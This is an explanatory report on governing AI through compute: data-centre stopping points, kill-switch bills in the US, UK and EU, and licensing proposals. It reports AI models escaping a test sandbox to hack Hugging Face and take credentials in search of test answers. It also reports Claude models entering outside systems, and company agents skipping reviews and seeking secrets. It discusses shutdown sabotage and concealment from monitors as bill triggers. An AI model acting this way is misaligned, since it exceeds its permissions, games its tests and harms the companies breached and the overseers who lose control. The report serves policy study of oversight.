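# Controlling AI Computing Power Through Data-Centre Kill Switches and Licensing

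## What a large AI data centre is and where it can be stopped

Compute governance is the control of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that trains and runs it. The most capable current AI models, known as frontier models, depend on very large numbers of specialised chips, and whoever controls those chips can decide what runs on them. Governments and researchers have proposed two main ways to use that control. The first is a stop mechanism, which is any technical and organisational means of halting an AI system or the hardware it runs on. It is popularly called a "kill switch", a term that also appears in the titles of bills. The second is a licence, an official permission that the law requires for an activity such as building a large data centre or training a very large model. A licence usually carries conditions, and the authority that grants it can withdraw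 it. A stop mechanism is used in an emergency to halt something already running, while a licence is required before the activity begins. An authority could combine the two by making a working stop mechanism a condition of a licence.

How well kill switches or licensing would work depends a good deal on what a data centre physically is, who owns its parts and what else runs there.

### The parts of a data centre

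Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as a set of buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, that share an owner or operator and house hardware specialised for AI. The buildings contain rows of cabinets called racks, which hold servers containing the AI chips, most often graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A common Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 chips. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in data centres that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts.

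Training a large model splits one calculation across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, and a wider network of switches and cables joins the racks. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, reports that the wider network can connect hundreds of thousands of chips into a single machine. Microsoft stacked the racks on two storeys to shorten the cables between them. Other fibre lines lead out of the site, carrying users' requests, the model's answers and, at Fairwater, traffic between data centres in different states.

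Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so they overheat if their cooling stops. At this density fans cannot remove the heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers.

The power comes through a substation from the grid, from gas turbines that the company installs nearby, or from both. Batteries and rows of diesel generators typically stand by in case the main supply fails. The plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centres for the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 emergency generators. Microsoft's Atlanta site, however, relies on a dependable grid connection and has no on-site generators or backup batteries for the AI chips, so cutting the grid supply would affect the two sites quite differently.

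Colossus 2, an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has an IT power of 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is the capacity of its computing hardware without the cooling, and it exceeds the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. The site's chips equal about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, and the site cost an estimated $35.8 billion. Land clearing began in February 2025, and the first group of chips seems to have been running by that October. To get power quickly, the owner installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there.

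By November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed Colossus 2 in power capacity, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80 per cent of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site.

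### Training and serving

Data centres train AI models and serve them. In training, a model processes vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Serving is running the finished model to answer requests or to act as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. A frontier training run occupies tens of thousands of chips. One copy of the finished model needs far fewer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates perhaps a few dozen. But a popular model runs as many copies at once, so serving takes more chips in total than training. The paper cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that serving made up 90 per cent of its AI workload.

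One model usually runs at several sites, partly because demand is too large for one site and partly because the chips' location hardly matters to the user. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs about 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A developer can therefore send each request to any site where it has free chips. Many developers also rent from more than one owner. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1, and it shares Colossus 2 with the coding company Cursor and the owner, SpaceXAI. An order to close Colossus 2 would affect all three companies, but Anthropic would still have its chips at New Carlisle, Indiana.

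Training is easier to trace to one site, at least for now. Microsoft reports that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, and it has built long-distance links so that several sites can work together. Epoch AI's best guess, held with little confidence, was that single-site training would stay the norm for another two years because the largest sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. Companies might still spread a run over several sites to use spare electricity.

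### The points at which a system can be stopped

A large AI system runs across many machines, so it has no single plug to pull, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Somebody could halt it at any of several points, and these belong to different people.

| Point | What a stop does there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model software | Halts one agent, disables one ability, or stops the model answering at all | Developer |
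| User accounts | Cuts off a customer, a password or key, or a pattern of use | Developer, or a cloud provider that sells access to the model |
| Chips | Takes machines away from a job; in some proposed designs, withholds the permission a chip needs to run | Cloud provider or other chip owner; the chip maker, for controls built into the chip |
| Network | Separates the chips from each other, or the site from the outside world | Cloud provider or site operator; telecoms carriers for the outside lines |
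| Facility | Shuts down halls or buildings, or their cooling | Site operator |
| Power | Disconnects the grid supply, the turbines and the backup | Utility for the grid; site operator for everything on its own land |

A state rarely controls any of these points itself. It can give orders to those who do, if they are within its jurisdiction. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order measures ranging from suspending an account to reducing the compute a system receives to shutting the system down. The company would carry out every measure itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would get no access of their own to the developer's servers. The bill contains no provision for closing a building or cutting its power.

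A software stop can be very precise. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account without other customers noticing. But a software stop runs through the same computer systems that a misbehaving model may be able to tamper with, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Disconnecting a chip from its network or power supply needs no cooperation from the model, but it also stops everything else on the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever has physical possession of a chip can disconnect it, although operators normally prefer finer controls.

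Divided ownership also makes shutdown harder. At Colossus 2, Anthropic can switch off its own model, but the chips belong to SpaceXAI. The local utility can cut off grid power, but that would leave the turbines in Mississippi running. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run, the developer cannot stop the copies. Only the owner of the machine running a copy controls it.

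### The case for regulating compute

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle regulate any of these. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, explained why compute seemed the best target for regulation. They first argued that compute matters greatly, because the amount behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010 and more of it had reliably produced more capable models. They then named four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients.

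A large AI data centre here means one that draws dozens of megawatts and covers several football fields, though the largest now draw around a thousand megawatts. Such a site can be detected because its chillers, generators and substations show up in satellite images. Epoch AI, a private group, finds data centres using these images, permits and news reports. Its *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. Who rents the chips inside a data centre is often secret, however, and a regulator would need reports from the operator to learn what they are computing, which raises questions of privacy.

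Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Anyone using AI chips must own or rent them, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. By contrast, once somebody publishes data or algorithms, others can copy them for almost nothing and nobody can recall them.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas talent has no comparable measures. A rule can therefore set a threshold above which it applies. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No publicly known model had reached that figure when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

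Finally, very few companies make the hardware. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands could build. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a buyer these firms refuse cannot quickly find another supplier.

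Most industries face rules on how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons for also regulating the making of an AI model. First, a finished model can run on so little hardware that a regulator would miss many of its copies, especially after a theft or a public release. Second, a model can do damage out of proportion to the job it was given, even when its developer uses it only internally. They thought internal use might be more dangerous if precautions were poor, because the model would have closer access to private code and its own weights.

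The paper reports disagreement among its contributors about which measures are desirable. It lists objections, particularly to licensing, which could raise barriers to competitors, concentrate power, and let the regulated companies capture the regulator. It also cautions that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that some dangerous specialised models need little of it. Since early 2024, progress in algorithms and chips has weakened parts of the case for controlling compute.

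### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Two years later, there was a real example of the worry about internal use. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent had been running on its own models. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), these included the newly launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

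OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, with some of the usual restrictions reduced. The models left that environment, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets on its platform. OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public. The company also said that after the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

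The models were OpenAI's own and no outside customer was involved, so the company already controlled the stopping points nearest to the software. It seems to have lacked a timely warning. The models were loose on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity when its monitoring raises an alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company told Axios that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had got into other companies' systems through internet access that an outside contractor had left open by mistake.

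Lawmakers in Washington have cited the breach ever since, but drafts of two of that summer's bills, which are commonly described as a response to it, predate its disclosure. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the breach when they announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The posted draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) established. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on the oversight of frontier models, grew out of a June draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

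## Laws and bills that would require a way to shut AI down

OpenAI could deactivate the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had kept the ability to do so. One supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act argues in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, that no US law guarantees developers this ability. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general statutes govern it. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

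Legislators in California, Washington and London have proposed laws specifically to require a way to shut AI down. The proposals differ on what should be shut down and who should decide, and few require anyone to check beforehand that the shutdown mechanism works.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first prominent bill of this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant halting the training and any copies of the model or its derivatives that the developer controlled. Developers of open-weight models would therefore not have had to stop copies that others had downloaded.

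The developer also had to state in advance when it would shut the model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Another clause would have required any data-centre operator with a very large computing cluster, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a covered model. If a developer rented chips from such an operator, both companies would therefore have had a switch, but state officials would not. California's attorney general could have sued a company that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction, but could not have ordered a shutdown directly.

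Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

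### The AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill that Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026 would let the government order a shutdown. It covers any AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum number of operations, so the amount of computing needed to reach the threshold depends on the price. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2, $100 million buys 50 million hours, but if the price falls to $1, a developer can use twice as much computing without being covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this when updating the bill's main definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

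For the bill to apply, a company must also operate the system or build it into a product, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar interface, and have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that sum. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These conditions may leave out the models that prompted the current debate. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff is not offering it to anyone else and may earn nothing from it directly. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research prototype. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test when they escaped. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in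 a controlled environment, which the models had left, and that OpenAI had already launched the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A court might accept either reading of the bill.

The bill's omission of open-weight models is clearer. Ted Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect them, according to his office's *AI kill switch bill*, but he did not rule out adding them to an alert system later.

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the system answering requests, end all users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The list does not include training, which SB 1047 covered explicitly. The company would also have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

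The Secretary must also consider, but need not adopt, a requirement for a graduated response when there is credible evidence that an incident may be coming. The company could start by slowing the system, limiting its users or reducing its computing power. It could then disable one capability, suspend the system or shut it down, and move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

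**What would allow an order.** The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
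- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the first requires damage. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, the system's own data, an inspection or another forensic review, and would report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline in hours for a shutdown, no expiry date for an order and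 no conditions for switching a system back on.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For a company at the $500 million threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology. For a company earning $50 billion a year, one day at that rate would equal about three and a half hours of revenue, which might not be enough to make it switch off its main product.

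H.R. 9917 was still before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in late August 2026. Under the bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but companies could choose whether to follow them. The bill would not require shutdown rehearsals.

### Who should hold the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would instead leave the switch with the companies. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on 16 September 2026.

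There are good practical reasons to let the developer decide. Its engineers know the system best and can tell a real emergency from a faulty alarm. They can also act at once, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires a formal determination and consultation with two other senior officials. In most emergencies the company would probably decide first. Leaving the decision with the company also prevents a government from using the switch against the company or its customers.

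But a developer that stops a popular model loses money and may lose customers to a rival that keeps running. It may also be slow to admit that it has lost control of its own system. An outside authority is most useful when the developer has a reason to delay a shutdown.

The two approaches are partly compatible, because the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop a company from using its own mechanism before an order arrived. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued in the sponsors' announcement that such controls would help business, because developers able to stop their agents could release them sooner and sell them for higher-stakes work. If Beall is right, companies should be building good controls anyway, though a law would still matter for those that do not.

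### The British amendments

The American bills mainly concern developers, whereas the British proposals began with data centres. In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Sobel worked on the amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs supported it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

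UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed later regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems running in them. It would not have created a shutdown power immediately. Sobel told the Commons that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

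To order a shutdown, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system, acting autonomously or not, had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". This meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The test is narrower than the American trigger. A model that hid its actions from its developer would not justify a shutdown unless it had also compromised such a network.

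The regulations would have had to place four duties on operators of data centres used for AI. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, and to maintain a secure channel for the minister's orders. They would hold regular emergency exercises to check that an order could arrive safely and that staff could act on it. After a shutdown, they could restart only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The American bill has no equivalent of the last two duties.

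The minister would have had to explain an order to Parliament within seven days and seek a debate in both Houses. If an operator seemed to be breaking the rules, or about to, officials could close its premises or turn off its systems themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements, add new ones or award compensation. As drafted, this right covers the enforcement measures but not the original shutdown order. An operator could presumably challenge that order through judicial review, the ordinary route for contesting a minister's decision.

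Under the amendment, ministers would also have published guidance on how planning and licensing authorities could use their existing powers to help enforce the regulations, and public authorities would have had to take that guidance into account. A council considering a new data centre might therefore have asked whether the centre had a working shutdown system.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 but did not vote on it. They rejected all three of the other amendments they voted on that day, as the MP Valerie Vaz recorded in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

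Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), a list that runs to 21 August. The new text covered AI providers as well as data-centre operators, so a minister could also issue an order to the company behind a widely used model. Breaking the regulations could bring up to two years in prison. The revision inserted a new subsection on sentences without correcting the references after it, so the clauses on written notice and the High Court referred to the wrong powers.

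Kidron proposed a further amendment to address the risk that an AI system might resist a stop order. It would require certain AI services to get approval from the government's AI Security Institute before they became available in Britain. Providers would have to show that their systems lacked dangerous abilities, including the ability to evade human oversight or shutdown. That would be a demanding test, because developers would have to prove that an ability was absent.

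By early September the Lords committee had moved past the shutdown amendment, which would have added a clause after clause 29. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) begins at clause 37. A Grand Committee takes no votes, so an amendment can pass there only if nobody objects. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham's government publicly rejected the idea on 11 September, arguing that Britain could not turn AI off alone and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials were still considering whether more targeted measures might be necessary. The government's own amendment in October was about gathering information on AI incidents.

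Clement-Jones had argued that ministers lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The gap may be narrower than he suggested, because another part of the bill lets ministers give regulated companies directions in the interests of national security, and a future government might try to use that power to close a data centre. The amendment would have removed any doubt about whether ministers could order a shutdown. More importantly, it would have made operators prepare before an emergency, which a general power to give directions may not do.

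### The EU's power over models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model and request that its developer limit its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model from sale there and continue to run it elsewhere or use it internally.

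Article 55 of the Act requires continuing risk assessment, cybersecurity and prompt reports of serious incidents for the most capable models. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot notes that Article 55 does not mention a red button. However, Article 14 requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a comparable procedure. That control is for the person using one particular system, and a 2026 amendment postponed the requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

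The Commission's power to act on a model that is still in testing is less clear. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the exemption meant the Act did not cover tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument is stronger for a prototype that nobody outside the company has used than for a model already on sale. It is also unclear whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as real-world testing. The Commission seems willing to pursue the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

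| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act | UK Lords amendment | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is stopped | Training, the model and derivatives under the developer's control; a customer's computing resources | An account, user access or the whole system | Data centres or widely used AI systems | A model's availability in the EU |
| Who orders it | Developer or cluster operator; a court could issue an injunction | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | European Commission |
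| Trigger | Conditions set in the developer's safety plan | Deaths, major damage, sabotage of shutdown, concealment or loss of control | AI-related compromise of an important network that poses a catastrophic risk | Breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |
| Speed | "Promptly" | "As soon as practicable" | Left to regulations | No fixed time |
| Court review | State courts | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | High Court, for enforcement measures | EU courts |
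| Testing of the shutdown | Yearly outside audit of compliance; no drills | No drills; voluntary standards | Regular emergency exercises | No drills |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In committee in late August 2026 | Government rejected it in September 2026 | In force; Commission powers since August 2026 |

### Objections and replies

An administration could use the power to shut down AI, or the threat of it, against a company it disliked or one of that company's customers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would let the Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a single account that the Secretary considered likely to break the law, or even just the company's terms of service. The Secretary could do this only after a covered incident, but three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, and the Secretary would also decide the first appeal.

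The bill requires proportionality and a report to Congress, and it allows for court review. The British amendments would have added a quick parliamentary debate. But these safeguards mostly apply after the system has been shut down. Neither text makes an order expire automatically if a court or the legislature doesn't approve it within a few days. Such a limit would address much of the objection without slowing the first response.

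An attacker might trigger a shutdown system to cause damage. MPs discussed a similar danger during the June debate on Sobel's amendment. The chair of Parliament's national security committee recalled that Norway and Denmark had found hundreds of buses imported from China with kill switches that could have disabled their public transport. Opponents of the Clipper chip, a US encryption scheme of the 1990s with built-in government access, raised a related objection.

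The danger depends on whether the secure channel controls the equipment directly. If it does, an attacker who takes it over could shut down many sites at once. A forged order would have to deceive someone at the data centre if the channel carries only a message that a person there must confirm before acting. The British amendments left this choice to later regulations. The American bill mostly avoids the problem because it would give the government no connection to companies' controls.

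Shutting down a data centre could harm people who depend on it. The British bill regulates data centres because so much else relies on them, and Sobel quoted the government's view that they "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Closing one to protect a hospital network might also cut off software that the hospital uses. The ThoughtSpot executive makes a similar point about companies, which may run thousands of models and agents on shared systems. Stopping them all because one agent misbehaved could do more harm than the agent did.

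This is a serious objection to closing a whole data centre, and the British amendments contained no specific protection for its other customers. It applies less to the American bill, which would allow an order against one account and require the Secretary to consider the effect on critical infrastructure. The executive would prefer to know which systems an agent can reach and to revoke its access to one of them without disturbing the rest. That is close to the lower steps of the bill's graduated response. But a company can fall back on an earlier model only if it has kept one ready, which the bill does not clearly require.

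Some of the American definitions of loss of control are vague enough that they could include fairly ordinary faults, such as skipping a code review, for which few people would want the government to shut down a major model. Jack Miller's *Cyber security* describes what his company, HelmGuard, found when it began monitoring its own AI agents. They had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to obtain secrets from a live system before the company's defences stopped it. If a covered model did these things, an official could plausibly call it loss of control, since the system had acted against instructions or altered a restriction.

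The case for broad triggers is that they allow action on early signs of danger, before damage occurs. A model that sabotages its shutdown mechanism may be harder to stop later, so waiting until it had killed ten people would make little sense. The proportionality requirement should also rule out a full shutdown for a minor fault. Still, the bill would be easier to defend if it defined a "high-stakes context" and required concealment to be serious. The British trigger has the opposite weakness, because a shutdown order may come too late once an AI system has compromised an important network and threatens a catastrophe.

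A kill switch that covers only part of the problem may persuade people that the whole problem is under control. Newsom raised this concern about small models in 2024, and the AI Kill Switch Act leaves the same gap for open-weight models. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports another objection, that British companies would still depend on foreign technology. The ThoughtSpot executive adds that a shutdown power would not have prevented the recent escapes from test environments, which resulted from poor configuration and monitoring.

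That is probably true, but prevention is only part of the purpose. A quick stop could have shortened the Hugging Face breach if someone had noticed it in time. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, Clement-Jones presented the British power as a last resort, which assumes that other precautions will also exist. The more troubling possibility is that a company discovers during an emergency that its switch does not work. Drills are the obvious answer, but of the proposals compared here, only the British amendments required them.

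### Public opinion

Poll results on AI laws depend heavily on the wording of the question, as with California's SB 1047 in 2024. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls on the bill that summer and found between 59 and 70 per cent in favour. One of its questions described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. It told respondents that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop models, and that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines.

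The Chamber's wording was more misleading than the Institute's, because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. But the Institute's result is also weak evidence of support for a kill switch, because people can favour safety tests and liability without wanting a minister to be able to close a data centre.

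## Proposals to license data centres, chips and training runs

Under a licensing system, an authority could refuse permission before a company builds a data centre, buys chips or starts a training run. Neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to get permission before training a model. Baroness Kidron's amendment would have required approval before certain AI services reached British users, but by then the model would already exist and somebody could have stolen it.

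### Four activities that could need a licence

A government could require a licence to build or run a data centre, to buy or hold AI chips, to train a model, or to rent computing power to customers. These activities are often split between companies. In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, thinks regulating only the release would be a mistake, because a rival country could steal a model from a badly secured data centre during training. Most published proposals leave the details of inspection and renewal open, and a legislature would probably borrow them from existing licences.

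The operator of a data centre would apply for a licence before construction, when it requested planning permission, and state who owned the site, how it got its power and how many chips it would hold. Conditions might cover security, a working stop mechanism and a ceiling on capacity. This is the easiest licence to inspect, because a large site is hard to hide and cannot move. It should probably come up for renewal whenever the operator replaces the chips, since new chips can multiply a site's computing power without making the building any bigger. Withdrawing the licence would be harder, because an authority would hesitate to close a site as costly and widely shared as Colossus 2 over one broken condition. It would more likely limit the site's capacity until the operator fixed the problem.

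A chip licence would cover the hardware wherever it went. The buyer would apply for the licence, and Nvidia or a dealer would check it before delivering the chips. The holder might have to record serial numbers, report where the chips were and get approval before reselling them, so that inspectors could compare the chips with the record. Export licences already impose similar conditions on some sales abroad, but an American company needs no licence to buy the same chips for use at home.

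If the authority withdrew a chip licence, it would have to seize the hardware or force a sale, unless the chips themselves needed permission to run. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes such chips in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). An authority would license a set amount of computing for training models or running them for users, and the licensee would need new permission once that amount was used up. If the allowances were small, licensees would have to renew them almost continuously.

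A training licence could cover a single run or all of a developer's runs for a year or two. The developer would describe the planned run and its safety precautions, and the authority could require secure storage of the weights and tests at regular intervals during training. Inspectors could estimate the computation used in a run in two ways. They could multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the running time. For the most common design of language model, they could multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data and by six. A model with a trillion weights that trained on 17 trillion tokens would have needed about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If the two estimates were far apart, the developer would have to explain why.

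A licence for a single training run would expire when the run ended. Withdrawing it early would stop the training, but developers save copies of the weights as they go, and the latest copy might already be very capable. The authority would have to decide who could keep that copy and whether anyone could run it.

Cloud companies would need a licence to rent out large amounts of computing power. They would have to verify who their customers were, as banks do, and refuse to host a large training run without a training licence. A provider can easily see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but usually not what the customer is computing, so inspectors would mostly compare billing records with training licences. A customer could still split a run among several providers, and only an authority that combined their records would notice. Renewal could depend on a yearly audit. If a provider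 lost its licence, its customers would be given time to move, except in an emergency.

### How far the proposals go

The early proposals focused on developers. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, ways to enforce them, and requirements for developers to register with the government and report to it. The strictest option they suggested was requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

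That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Developers would have to test their models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. Under the senators' 2025 bill, the Department of Energy would instead test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and developers who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

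ControlAI, the group behind Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain, wants licences for hardware as well. *A Narrow Path*, its plan to prevent human extinction from AI, proposes a licensing system under which national regulators could stop a training run or permanently revoke a licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* adapts the idea for the United States. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and would have to submit a plan that included shutdown procedures. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would also need a licence, and would have to track their hardware and check their customers.

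Companies that built applications on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, stating the purpose and the sector. The regulator would automatically approve applications that closely resembled existing ones. ControlAI would also ban certain abilities in models of any size, including the ability to improve other AI systems. That ban could affect a lot of ordinary work, since AI developers now use their models to write much of their own code.

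Aguirre's plan also sets an upper limit. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give an example in which American developers would register training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A closely connected cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data from the hardware. Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or run one at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, unless countries agreed by treaty to raise the limits.

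Below those limits, the rules would depend on whether a system was strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. If it was strong in two of them, the developer would have to register it before training and, before release, get official approval of a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risk is low enough. If it was strong in all three, the government would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began, and the finished system would need a kill switch that nobody could remove. Today's frontier models would probably fall into this last group. But nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so officials would be relying on a forecast.

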